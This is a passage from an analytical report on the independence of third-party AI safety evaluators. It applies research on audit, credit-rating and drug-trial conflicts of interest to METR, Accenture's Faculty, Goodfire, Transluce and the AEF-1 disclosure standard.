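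The 80% figure depends almost entirely on METR's judgement, so it matters whether METR had reason to prefer that answer. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, so it at least wasn't just confirming what it already believed about Anthropic's speed. This is weaker evidence about AI's share of the acceleration, which even people inside the company disagreed about.

The conclusion about bottlenecks is the weakest. Infobae reported that METR had no confidence in it because METR's understanding kept changing as it received more detailed information. Another evaluator with the same access might well read the evidence differently. The lack of a known bottleneck doesn't establish that none exists, which matters to anyone planning around another year of acceleration.

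## What happens when the inspected firm pays

The more a developer redacts, the more readers depend on the evaluator's judgement, and that judgement could favour whoever pays the evaluator or gives it access. Nobody seems to have measured this effect among AI evaluators. But economists and psychologists have spent decades studying the firm-pays model in many other industries, where the inspected company chooses and pays its inspector.

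### The price of an unwelcome report

US law requires listed companies to pay outside auditors to check their accounts. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. The most obvious risk when the client pays is that the auditor will discover a problem but not report it.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out DeAngelo's reasoning. Auditors competing for a new client bid less than the first year's work will cost them. They expect to earn the money back later, once they know the client's books and can do the work more cheaply. Those later profits depend on keeping the client, which gives the client leverage over its auditor. But an auditor that hides a problem also risks losing its other clients if they find out.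 DeAngelo treated the profits from those other clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if caught cheating.

This reduces to a simple comparison (simpler than DeAngelo's own model). Suppose an evaluator has found something serious and is deciding whether to report it. Four quantities matter:

- *V* is the value of the future work it hopes to get from the company.
- *d* is the added chance of losing that work after an adverse report.
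- *q* is the chance that someone exposes the problem and the evaluator's silence, if it conceals what it found.
- *R* is what the evaluator loses in that case.

Candour pays if

*q* × *R* ≥ *d* × *V*

If future work from the developer is worth $5 million and an adverse report raises the chance of losing it by 40 percentage points, that report costs the evaluator $2 million on average. If the evaluator has a 5% chance of being caught softening the report, honesty is the better business decision only if being caught would cost it more than $40 million.

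Many evaluators would report the problem anyway and accept the loss. The comparison shows only how much an arrangement relies on them to do so.

DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms would be more independent because they have more to lose. In the example, an evaluator with two other clients worth $5 million each could lose $10 million, so candour would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were at least 20%. With 100 other clients of the same value, a chance of 0.4% would be enough. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated DeAngelo's assumption that auditing a client gets cheaper with experience of that client. The comparison holds without that assumption if the client is worth keeping for some other reason.

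An auditor that also sells other services to a client could lose much more than the audit fee by annoying that client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite figures showing that services other than auditing brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits by 1999.

A large firm can also contain people who depend heavily on one client. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, calculated each client's weight from its sales. The largest client of each of the five biggest US audit firms made up less than 0.2% of its firm's total, but an average client made up about 8% of its local office's total. Losing that client would barely affect the firm as a whole, but the office may have to cut staff and its partners may earn less.

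Exposure also tends to come late. If an evaluator discounts future losses by 10% a year and exposure takes five years, the required loss rises from $40 million to about $64 million. Moore and colleagues add that people tend to risk a larger loss rather than accept a smaller, certain one.

Besides reporting the finding candidly or staying silent, the evaluator could describe it in milder words, which may be enough to keep the client and is very hard to prove dishonest. If that cut the chance of exposure to 0.5%, blunter wording would make financial sense only if exposure would lose the evaluator at least $400 million. The firm-pays model would therefore probably produce many mild reports and relatively few false ones.

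### An evaluator that works for free

*V* covers anything valuable that the company can withhold, so it isn't zero for an evaluator that takes no fee but needs access. The evaluator may need the company's models, data and staff to do its research, recruit good people and show donors results. One way to estimate *V* is to ask what the evaluator would pay to keep its access. If the answer is $3 million, and *d* and *q* are the same as before, candour leaves the evaluator better off only if exposure would cost it at least $24 million.

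Refusing fees still helps, because it removes part of *V*. But access may be harder to replace than money, because an evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another, while only the developer can let it study the developer's unreleased models. METR acknowledged this kind of pressure in its Hugging Face report, which it wrote without a fee.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. From 2001 to 2010, two shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when they came from companies in which these two shareholders had important holdings. The gap grew with the size of the holding and how long they had held it. Ownership seems to have influenced the ratings, even though both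 agencies also had ordinary customers to please.

### Bias without dishonesty

Moore and colleagues think that evaluators who knowingly hide something, like those discussed so far, are the exception. They describe "moral seduction", in which pressure to slant a conclusion builds gradually and most professionals don't notice it. The psychological research they review suggests that people with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and are more critical of evidence that doesn't. This happens even when both sides of a dispute see the same information, and it affects professional auditors too.

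An evaluator who likes the developer's staff may respond to an alarming test result by looking for a bug, running the test again, and asking the developer for an innocent explanation. These are all good practices. But if the evaluator skips them when a result is reassuring, it will correct only the errors that make the developer look bad, and its report will be too favourable even though it believes everything it wrote.

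In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in experiments that affiliation with an interested party biased people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public statements matched their private judgements, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

Another pattern in the 2006 paper seems especially relevant to reviews of risk reports. People are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. A financial auditor judges accounts the client has already drawn up, and an evaluator reviewing a risk report likewise judges a conclusion the developer has already written.

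The other pattern is escalation. The paper offers a hypothesis for how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen could have come to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse also brought Andersen down. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor accepts it because objecting would raise questions about the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it. By the fourth, both are covering it up. The same could happen to an evaluator that reviews a developer's risk reports year after year. If it accepts thin evidence about a weak model, it may find it awkward to reject the same kind of evidence about a stronger one.

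A bigger penalty would deter an evaluator who is considering a lie, but it would do little to reduce a bias the evaluator can't see. Who the evaluator answers to may also matter. Moore and colleagues argue that people who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known views, such as a client, tend to find reasons to agree with it. People think more critically when they answer to experts whose opinion they value and can't easily guess. Andersen had an internal group of such experts, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on Enron.

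Unconscious bias is also very hard to prove in a single case. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held hearings on auditors' consulting work in 2000, the industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues compare this argument to asking for proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. Detecting the effect requires comparing many inspections done under different arrangements.

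### Shopping for a good report

A company can also get a flattering report from evaluators who are honest and unbiased. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three evaluators has a 30% chance of missing it, independently of the others. If the company hires one of them, it has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it hires all three and publishes only the best report, the chance that at least one is clean is

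1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The published report would be sincere, and it wouldn't mention the other two, which its author might not know about. But readers should trust it less. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has such a flaw, and the evaluators never raise a false alarm, a clean report from the only evaluator hired should lower the reader's estimate to about 23%. If the company picked the best of three reports, the estimate should fall only to about 40%.

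Shopping among evaluators helps a company less if the evaluators tend to miss the same things. If they always made the same mistakes, the company would gain nothing by hiring more than one.

A company can look for a lenient evaluator without buying several full reports. It can read evaluators' past work, or discuss methods with several of them before signing with one. It can also change evaluators from one year to the next, and Moore and colleagues cite evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. If enough companies choose this way, lenient evaluators will get most of the work even if no evaluator changes its standards. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, opposes the usual remedy but accepts that there is ample evidence of rating agencies winning business with ratings that are too high.

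### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with that regulator for two years. Their sample was 473 plants, about half of which they randomly assigned to a new system with four changes:

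1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was the same for every plant in the first year.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The engineers also took readings at some of the plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were below the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

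Many of the auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the sample.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. Better reports therefore led companies to change their behavior, which is presumably what the public wants from AI evaluation too.

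Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports from the same firm, they still found higher pollution readings under the new system. It is hard to attribute this difference to dishonest people being drawn to the old system.

The old system had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But the regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, so an auditor who made up a number ran little risk.

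The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes together. The random rechecks may have caused much of the improvement. False reporting also continued under the new system, with 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings at the same group of plants.

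### When rating agencies began to charge issuers

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For those four years, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's for bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging them too. Jiang and colleagues estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which was worth roughly $51,000 a year in lower interest to an issuer, in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or where the issuer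 had more to gain from a better rating.

S&P's ratings may also have risen partly because companies that pay for a rating give the agency better private information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looked at the same switch and found that the agencies charging issuers became relatively more accurate at predicting defaults, and did so earlier. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits.

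Both explanations could be partly right, and both may apply to AI evaluators. A developer may tell more to an evaluator it has hired and trusts, and the relationship may also make that evaluator more lenient. A reader would then have to choose between a well-informed but lenient report and a stricter one from someone who has seen much less.

Ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which participants' ratings tended to favour the client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Changing who pays can therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it.

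### Factories and drug trials

Large brands often have auditors check whether their suppliers keep to rules on child labour, working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill studied 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory over time and controlled for factors such as the auditors' training. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

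The study wasn't randomised. But the brands nearly always decided who would pay, so the result probably doesn't come from bad factories choosing to pay for their own audits.

The makeup of the audit team mattered about as much as who paid. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer violations, and mixed-gender teams recorded 7% more than all-male ones. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, a wider review by Short and Toffel, found that inspectors also tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with a company or can sell it other services.

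The effect in the factories is tiny compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One plausible reason is that the factories sometimes paid the auditor but seem to have rarely chosen it, while the plants in Gujarat did both. If so, the right to choose the auditor may distort audits more than the fee does. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that refusing a developer's money may not be enough if the developer can still replace the evaluator.

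Drug companies often fund trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded trials with others. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 other trials found that a product worked, one would expect about 64 out of 100 industry-funded trials to find the same.

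Some of this may be innocent, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. A similar pattern appears even among prominent trials that all had some industry funding. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

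The Cochrane reviewers couldn't explain the difference with the usual checks for bad methods. Industry-funded trials did as well as the others on most of these checks and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). But a sponsor can help its product before a well-run trial starts, for example by choosing a weak alternative to compare it with. An AI developer has the same opportunity when it chooses which claims an evaluator will test. Someone who checked only the evaluator's methods would find nothing wrong.

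The reviewers also found that in industry-funded trials, the conclusions matched the results less often (risk ratio 0.83). So a reader with time for only one part of a sponsored report should probably read the results.

### The case for reputation

The accounting profession has long argued that auditors have too much to lose by favouring a client, and some evidence supports this. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the next year. Clients hate these warnings, so an auditor afraid of losing fees should issue fewer of them. The paper found no significant link between these opinions and audit fees, consulting fees or total fees, and concluded that the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation probably outweighs the gain from pleasing a client.

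Reynolds and Francis got a result even more favourable to the auditors. Among 2,439 financially troubled US companies, 224 of which had received a going-concern warning, the clients that mattered most to a local audit office were more likely to get one. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the worse publicity and larger lawsuits that would follow a failed audit of a big client. They note that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would have exceeded the annual global revenue of any of the big audit firms. Francis sent the paper to the SEC while it was considering limits on auditors' consulting work, and signed the covering letter as KPMG Distinguished Research Professor. KPMG was one of the big audit firms. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but a sceptic might prefer evidence from researchers without such a tie.

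*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that serious errors in the accounts of US public companies have been relatively rare since 2007. It estimates that the market value lost when such errors come to light is about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year. That is a good record for an industry whose clients pay it. But it counts only errors that were discovered, and the PCAOB has overseen audit firms since 2002, so the record can't show how auditors would behave if clients paid them and no regulator oversaw them.

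Other researchers have found a link between fees and warnings. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher fees for other services issued fewer going-concern opinions. Biswas, Griffin and Lont, in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality*, found the same in the years around 2002. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern opinions and similar measures are too crude to detect a moderate loss of independence. If so, a study that finds no effect is only weak evidence that none exists.

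Part of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. The accounting researcher Nelson wanted more data before anyone changed the auditing system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform.

The findings from Gujarat and US auditing may conflict less than they appear to. A US auditor who approves the accounts of a company that soon collapses can expect lawsuits, so both *q* and *R* are fairly large. In Gujarat, *q* was close to zero. Reputation seems able to restrain inspectors when someone is likely to catch and punish them.

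Even an auditor with many clients to lose can fail, as Andersen did. Under DeAngelo's theory, its huge size should have made it one of the most reliable auditors in the world.

### Few clients and few evaluators

AI evaluation has fewer of the conditions that make reputation an effective check. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, predicts that auditors chosen by the companies they audit will be lenient so that the companies choose them again. The paper compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear security, and finds that governments tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, and a few companies dominated the market. Most of that describes advanced AI fairly well, but the paper doesn't measure whether the government-run systems worked better.

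There are few leading developers, so one of them can make up a large share of an evaluator's work. The evaluator also has few other clients to lose, and they might not leave. Companies want a credible financial auditor because investors insist on one, while plants in Gujarat could shop for an auditor known to be lenient. AI developers seem to be in between. A report from an evaluator that outside researchers respect is worth more to them than one nobody believes, but the White House accord that calls for outside evaluators isn't legally enforceable.

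The small number of evaluators helps in one respect, because a developer has fewer to choose from and others in the field would notice if it dropped a well-known one after a bad report. This should lower *d*, at least for the best-known evaluators. A new evaluator without a public reputation doesn't have this protection.

AI also has no settled standard for how much risk is too much. In Gujarat, an auditor had to report whether particulates were above or below 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and engineers could measure them again. Two evaluators of an AI model can disagree about whether a risk is "very low" without either being clearly wrong. This makes leniency harder to expose. It also makes unconscious bias more likely, because people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own side's favour.

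Some errors may never come to light. A going-concern opinion covers the following year, so everyone soon learns whether the company survived. But suppose an evaluator agrees that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, when the true figure is 2%. Then 98% of the time nothing happens, and the evaluator appears to have been right. If only a catastrophe would expose the mistake, *q* is 2%, and the $2 million loss from the earlier example would require an *R* of at least $100 million, which is more than a small evaluator has to lose.

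Smaller errors are more likely to come out than this example implies. They can come out through incidents, former employees, a later evaluator with better access, or the developer itself, as with the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters.

A nonprofit evaluator can lose donors and staff as well as clients. Those donors and staff may support it because they worry about AI, and they would probably be quick to leave if it went easy on a developer. That gives it a reason to be candid that an ordinary commercial firm may lack. It could also make the evaluator reluctant to say that a model is safe, much as ratings can lean towards investors when investors pay for them.

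## How AI evaluators are funded and what ties they have

The best-known AI evaluators are mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so they have no shareholders to please. But a nonprofit can still take fees from a developer or use the developer's models for free. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe less obvious ties. An evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company, and its staff may own shares in that company or later take jobs there. Koivula and Tlaie think share ownership is especially likely because some people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares right away.

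The table shows the known ties of eight evaluators as of 5 December 2026. A dash means only that the table has no information, not that the answer is no or that the evaluator has kept it secret.

| Evaluator | Fees from developers | Free model use or credits | Donors or owners | Other products or business with developers | Staff equity and moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments | Access and tokens from several developers | About $71 million in commitments reported in August 2026 | Advises developers on safety frameworks | Some staff came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; equity – |
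| Apollo Research | – | Tools and compute for its OpenAI pilot | – | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | – |
| Transluce | None for its OpenAI pilot | Compute, devices and workspace for the pilot | – | Makes Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents; sales to developers – | A co-author of one report had consulted for OpenAI; equity – |
| Goodfire | – | – | Anthropic invested in April 2025 | Uses its own platform in its work at OpenAI; reported takeover interest from OpenAI | – |
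| SecureBio | – | – | – | – | – |
| Faculty | Anthropic funds the work directly | – | Accenture | Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic | – |
| AVERI (AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) | – | – | – | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | – | – | UK government | – | – |

Even the table entries that are filled in are hard to compare. METR refuses payment for all its risk assessments, while Transluce's refusal covers one six-week pilot, and it is unclear whether developers pay Transluce for anything else.

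### METR's donors, tokens and colleagues

METR has the strictest published rules on money of the eight evaluators in the table. It takes no payment for risk assessments, and AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Its donations page, *Why donate?*, says it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Without the rule on directed gifts, an executive could ask a foundation to send the money.

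In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so that is more than $1.4 million each, though donors may pay it over several years. METR's finances could probably withstand a dispute with any one developer.

The rule on employees' gifts doesn't cover some people with a stake in AI, such as a developer's investors. AFP reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* lists the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's donors, along with organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good. METR's reply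 covers companies and executives but doesn't address the complaint about investors. Settling that complaint would require knowing which donors own large stakes in which developers.

METR says that developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access and free tokens, and that it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The practice goes back to its early pilots. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* includes an older statement that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had provided computing credits and some non-public access.

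The money involved may be fairly small. METR's team used about $400,000 in free credits for the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of the $71 million. METR could have paid for the credits itself, so the access is probably the bigger source of dependence.

METR also advises developers on their safety frameworks, so it could end up judging work it helped to shape, which financial auditors try to avoid. In September 2023, METR described the basic components of responsible scaling policies and explained why it found them promising. Anthropic calls its own framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Someone who helped design a type of policy may know its weak points better than anyone else, but may also be slow to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

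Critics have focused more on METR's personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where having lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as a conflict of interest, and argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy for Anthropic to remove.

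The accountancy comparison is fair, although it would be hard to staff an AI evaluator by the same rule while so few people understand how these companies train their models. METR's record is better than Gyges' conclusion suggests. In November it publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, though a team with no friends at the company might have been harsher.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This separation mainly protects Anthropic's secrets, but it should also make it harder for those researchers to argue for a milder report to keep their own projects going. However, it leaves fewer people at METR who can check a draft against the confidential evidence.

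### Anthropic's condition and Accenture's business

In October, Anthropic listed four things an outside evaluator of advanced models needs: expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the independence as economic and operational. Clubic defines it as owning no shares in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially or operationally.

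A month earlier, Anthropic had chosen Accenture's Faculty. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, so Faculty has trouble meeting the financial part of the condition. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Accenture as a whole hardly depends on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty is a much smaller business, and the people who write the reports may depend on this client far more than their parent company does. Researchers found the same difference in dependence between big audit firms and their local offices.

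The fee may be a smaller problem than Accenture's business ties to Anthropic. Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, and its joint business group with Anthropic gives it a reason to want customers to trust Anthropic's model, Claude. If Faculty, which is part of Accenture, reported a serious fault in Claude, those customers could become more reluctant to buy what another part of Accenture sells. An evaluator with no such business would have less to lose from the same finding, even if Anthropic paid it the same fee.

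Anthropic presents this commercial experience as an advantage, arguing that Accenture's understanding of how companies use AI informs its approach to safety. Anthropic also says that outside evaluators don't reduce its responsibility for its models. It points out that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. AFP reports that Anthropic decided to pay for the work itself for now because it was important and urgent.

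According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic will also use other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. More clients would make Faculty less dependent on Anthropic, and more evaluators would give the public other assessments to rely on, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling Claude.

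Anthropic's answer reasonably explains why it paid for the first months. It's a weaker defence of choosing Faculty, because Anthropic could have paid an evaluator that had no other business with it. Faculty also has less access and weaker publication rights than METR so far, though Reuters reports that Anthropic says this is because the partnership is at an early stage.

### Two developers with an interest in Goodfire

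In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Goodfire also has financial links to Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic took part in Goodfire's Series A, an early round of investment, in April 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. The report describes private talks, so it deserves some caution. If it's right, it's a fairly good sign that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but the company may still not want to offend a potential buyer.

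The two ties could bias Goodfire's findings in opposite directions. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might gain from a harsh report about it, while a firm hoping for a sale to OpenAI would have a reason to be lenient. These effects can't be assumed to cancel out. The ties matter less here than they would for the other three assessors because, as ITPro reported, the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. They would matter a lot if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's findings as independent evidence that its models are safe.

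### What AEF-1 asks

Several evaluators have tried to set common rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a standard called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. NPR reports that the group's chair is Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that an evaluator fills in for a particular evaluation. Bak-Coleman quotes its main rule on independence: the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another rule requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, including whether any of its staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor, and whether a competitor owns part of the evaluator.

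The first rule bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, even if the control is disclosed. Under the second, an evaluator in which a competitor holds shares can still do the evaluation as long as it tells readers about the shareholding. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would be an example if Anthropic still holds the shares and Goodfire reported under AEF-1.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter in some ways. It asks that developers not own or govern their embedded evaluators, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment or other reward depend on what the evaluator finds. The letter doesn't object to a flat fee, so Anthropic could pay Faculty directly without breaking this part of the letter, as long as the findings don't affect the payment. The letter came out on the same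 day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture.

The letter asks for access to the same systems, data, tools and offices that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, and for candid one-to-one conversations with staff. It cites AEF-1 as one example of terms that the field should develop and enforce. But an evaluator can use AEF-1 with far less access. Transluce, for example, will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, where its access falls well short of an employee's.

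The Forum identifies three early adopters of AEF-1 by linking to their work: Transluce's evaluation of how models behave around mental health, METR's spring report on four companies, and SecureBio's published principles. All three adopted it voluntarily. People who signed the letter do not necessarily follow AEF-1. The signatories include people from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and AVERI, who signed in a personal capacity.

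### Gaps in the standard

Bak-Coleman, who has written the most detailed criticism of AEF-1, thinks it makes compromised evaluations look independent. The first objection is that AEF-1 asks only whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too. PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

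Three cases show how this works in practice:

- METR's checklist for its autumn study of Anthropic recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, although one team member had discussed a job with the company during the study.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its spring report, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

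In the first case, readers learned of the talks only because METR disclosed them elsewhere in its report, which the checklist did not require. A less careful evaluator could have given the same "No" without mentioning the talks.

None of the three cases shows that anyone softened a finding. Someone who helped OpenAI study persuasion risks may well be better at spotting them. A longer look-back period wouldn't have to exclude such people, since its purpose would be to tell readers about their past ties. It also seems easy to adopt, because it adds only a few lines to a form.

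Job offers probably deserve more attention than shares. If an evaluator still owned $500,000 of stock in the developer and a harsh report lowered its value by 2%, the evaluator would lose $10,000. A job at the developer that paid $300,000 a year more than the evaluator's current one would be worth 30 times that loss in the first year, and the developer could withdraw the offer without explaining why.

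Bak-Coleman finds similar gaps elsewhere. The independence rule covers control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they also count ties to companies whose drugs compete with the one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1's checklist also has no specific question that would reveal that an evaluator's sister owns shares in the developer, or that one of the evaluator's donors has invested in it.

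Nonprofit evaluators that refuse developers' money may still receive donations from foundations whose wealth came partly from AI shares, and they may not know what those foundations own. An evaluator could at least ask its largest donors about their AI holdings and publish the answers, including any refusals.

AEF-1 also doesn't address an evaluator's hope of future access, and it's hard to see how any disclosure form could, because disclosing the hope doesn't remove it. METR has disclosed this worry more than once.

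Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 leaves out decades of research on conflicts of interest. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to the authors' own work. The conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes up about a page. Journal editors wrote that policy for the researchers who send them papers, whereas evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves. This may help explain why AEF-1 calls for so little information about evaluators' own careers.

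### Transluce's policy and OpenAI's rules

Transluce has an Independence and Transparency Policy, which it cites in its announcement of the OpenAI pilot. For the pilot, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI. If the restriction didn't cover staff, a developer could hire the evaluators individually for the same work.

OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest when it vets them for the pilot. This screening is no substitute for a check by Transluce itself, because a developer's idea of a conflict may differ from the public's. OpenAI has good reason to worry about an evaluator with ties to a rival, who could pass its secrets to that rival. But it has little incentive to reject an evaluator who hopes to work for OpenAI, which is the conflict readers have more reason to worry about.

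OpenAI said in September that developers and assessors should disclose conflicts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's November protocols also cover cooling-off periods, which typically make people wait before joining a developer they have evaluated or evaluating a former employer.

A two-year wait before an evaluator can join OpenAI would make a job offer during the evaluation much less tempting, but a two-month wait would hardly matter. The rule would also need to cover discussions about jobs, since most of the harm could happen before anyone signs a contract. Someone who leaves OpenAI to become an evaluator may still own shares and have friends there long after the wait is over, so disclosing these ties would still be useful.

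The ban on working inside two developers at once, discussed in the October talks, wouldn't make an evaluator less dependent on the company it was examining. The ban could increase that dependence if the evaluator had to give up other work to take the job.

### The FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over undisclosed funding in AI evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for its development.
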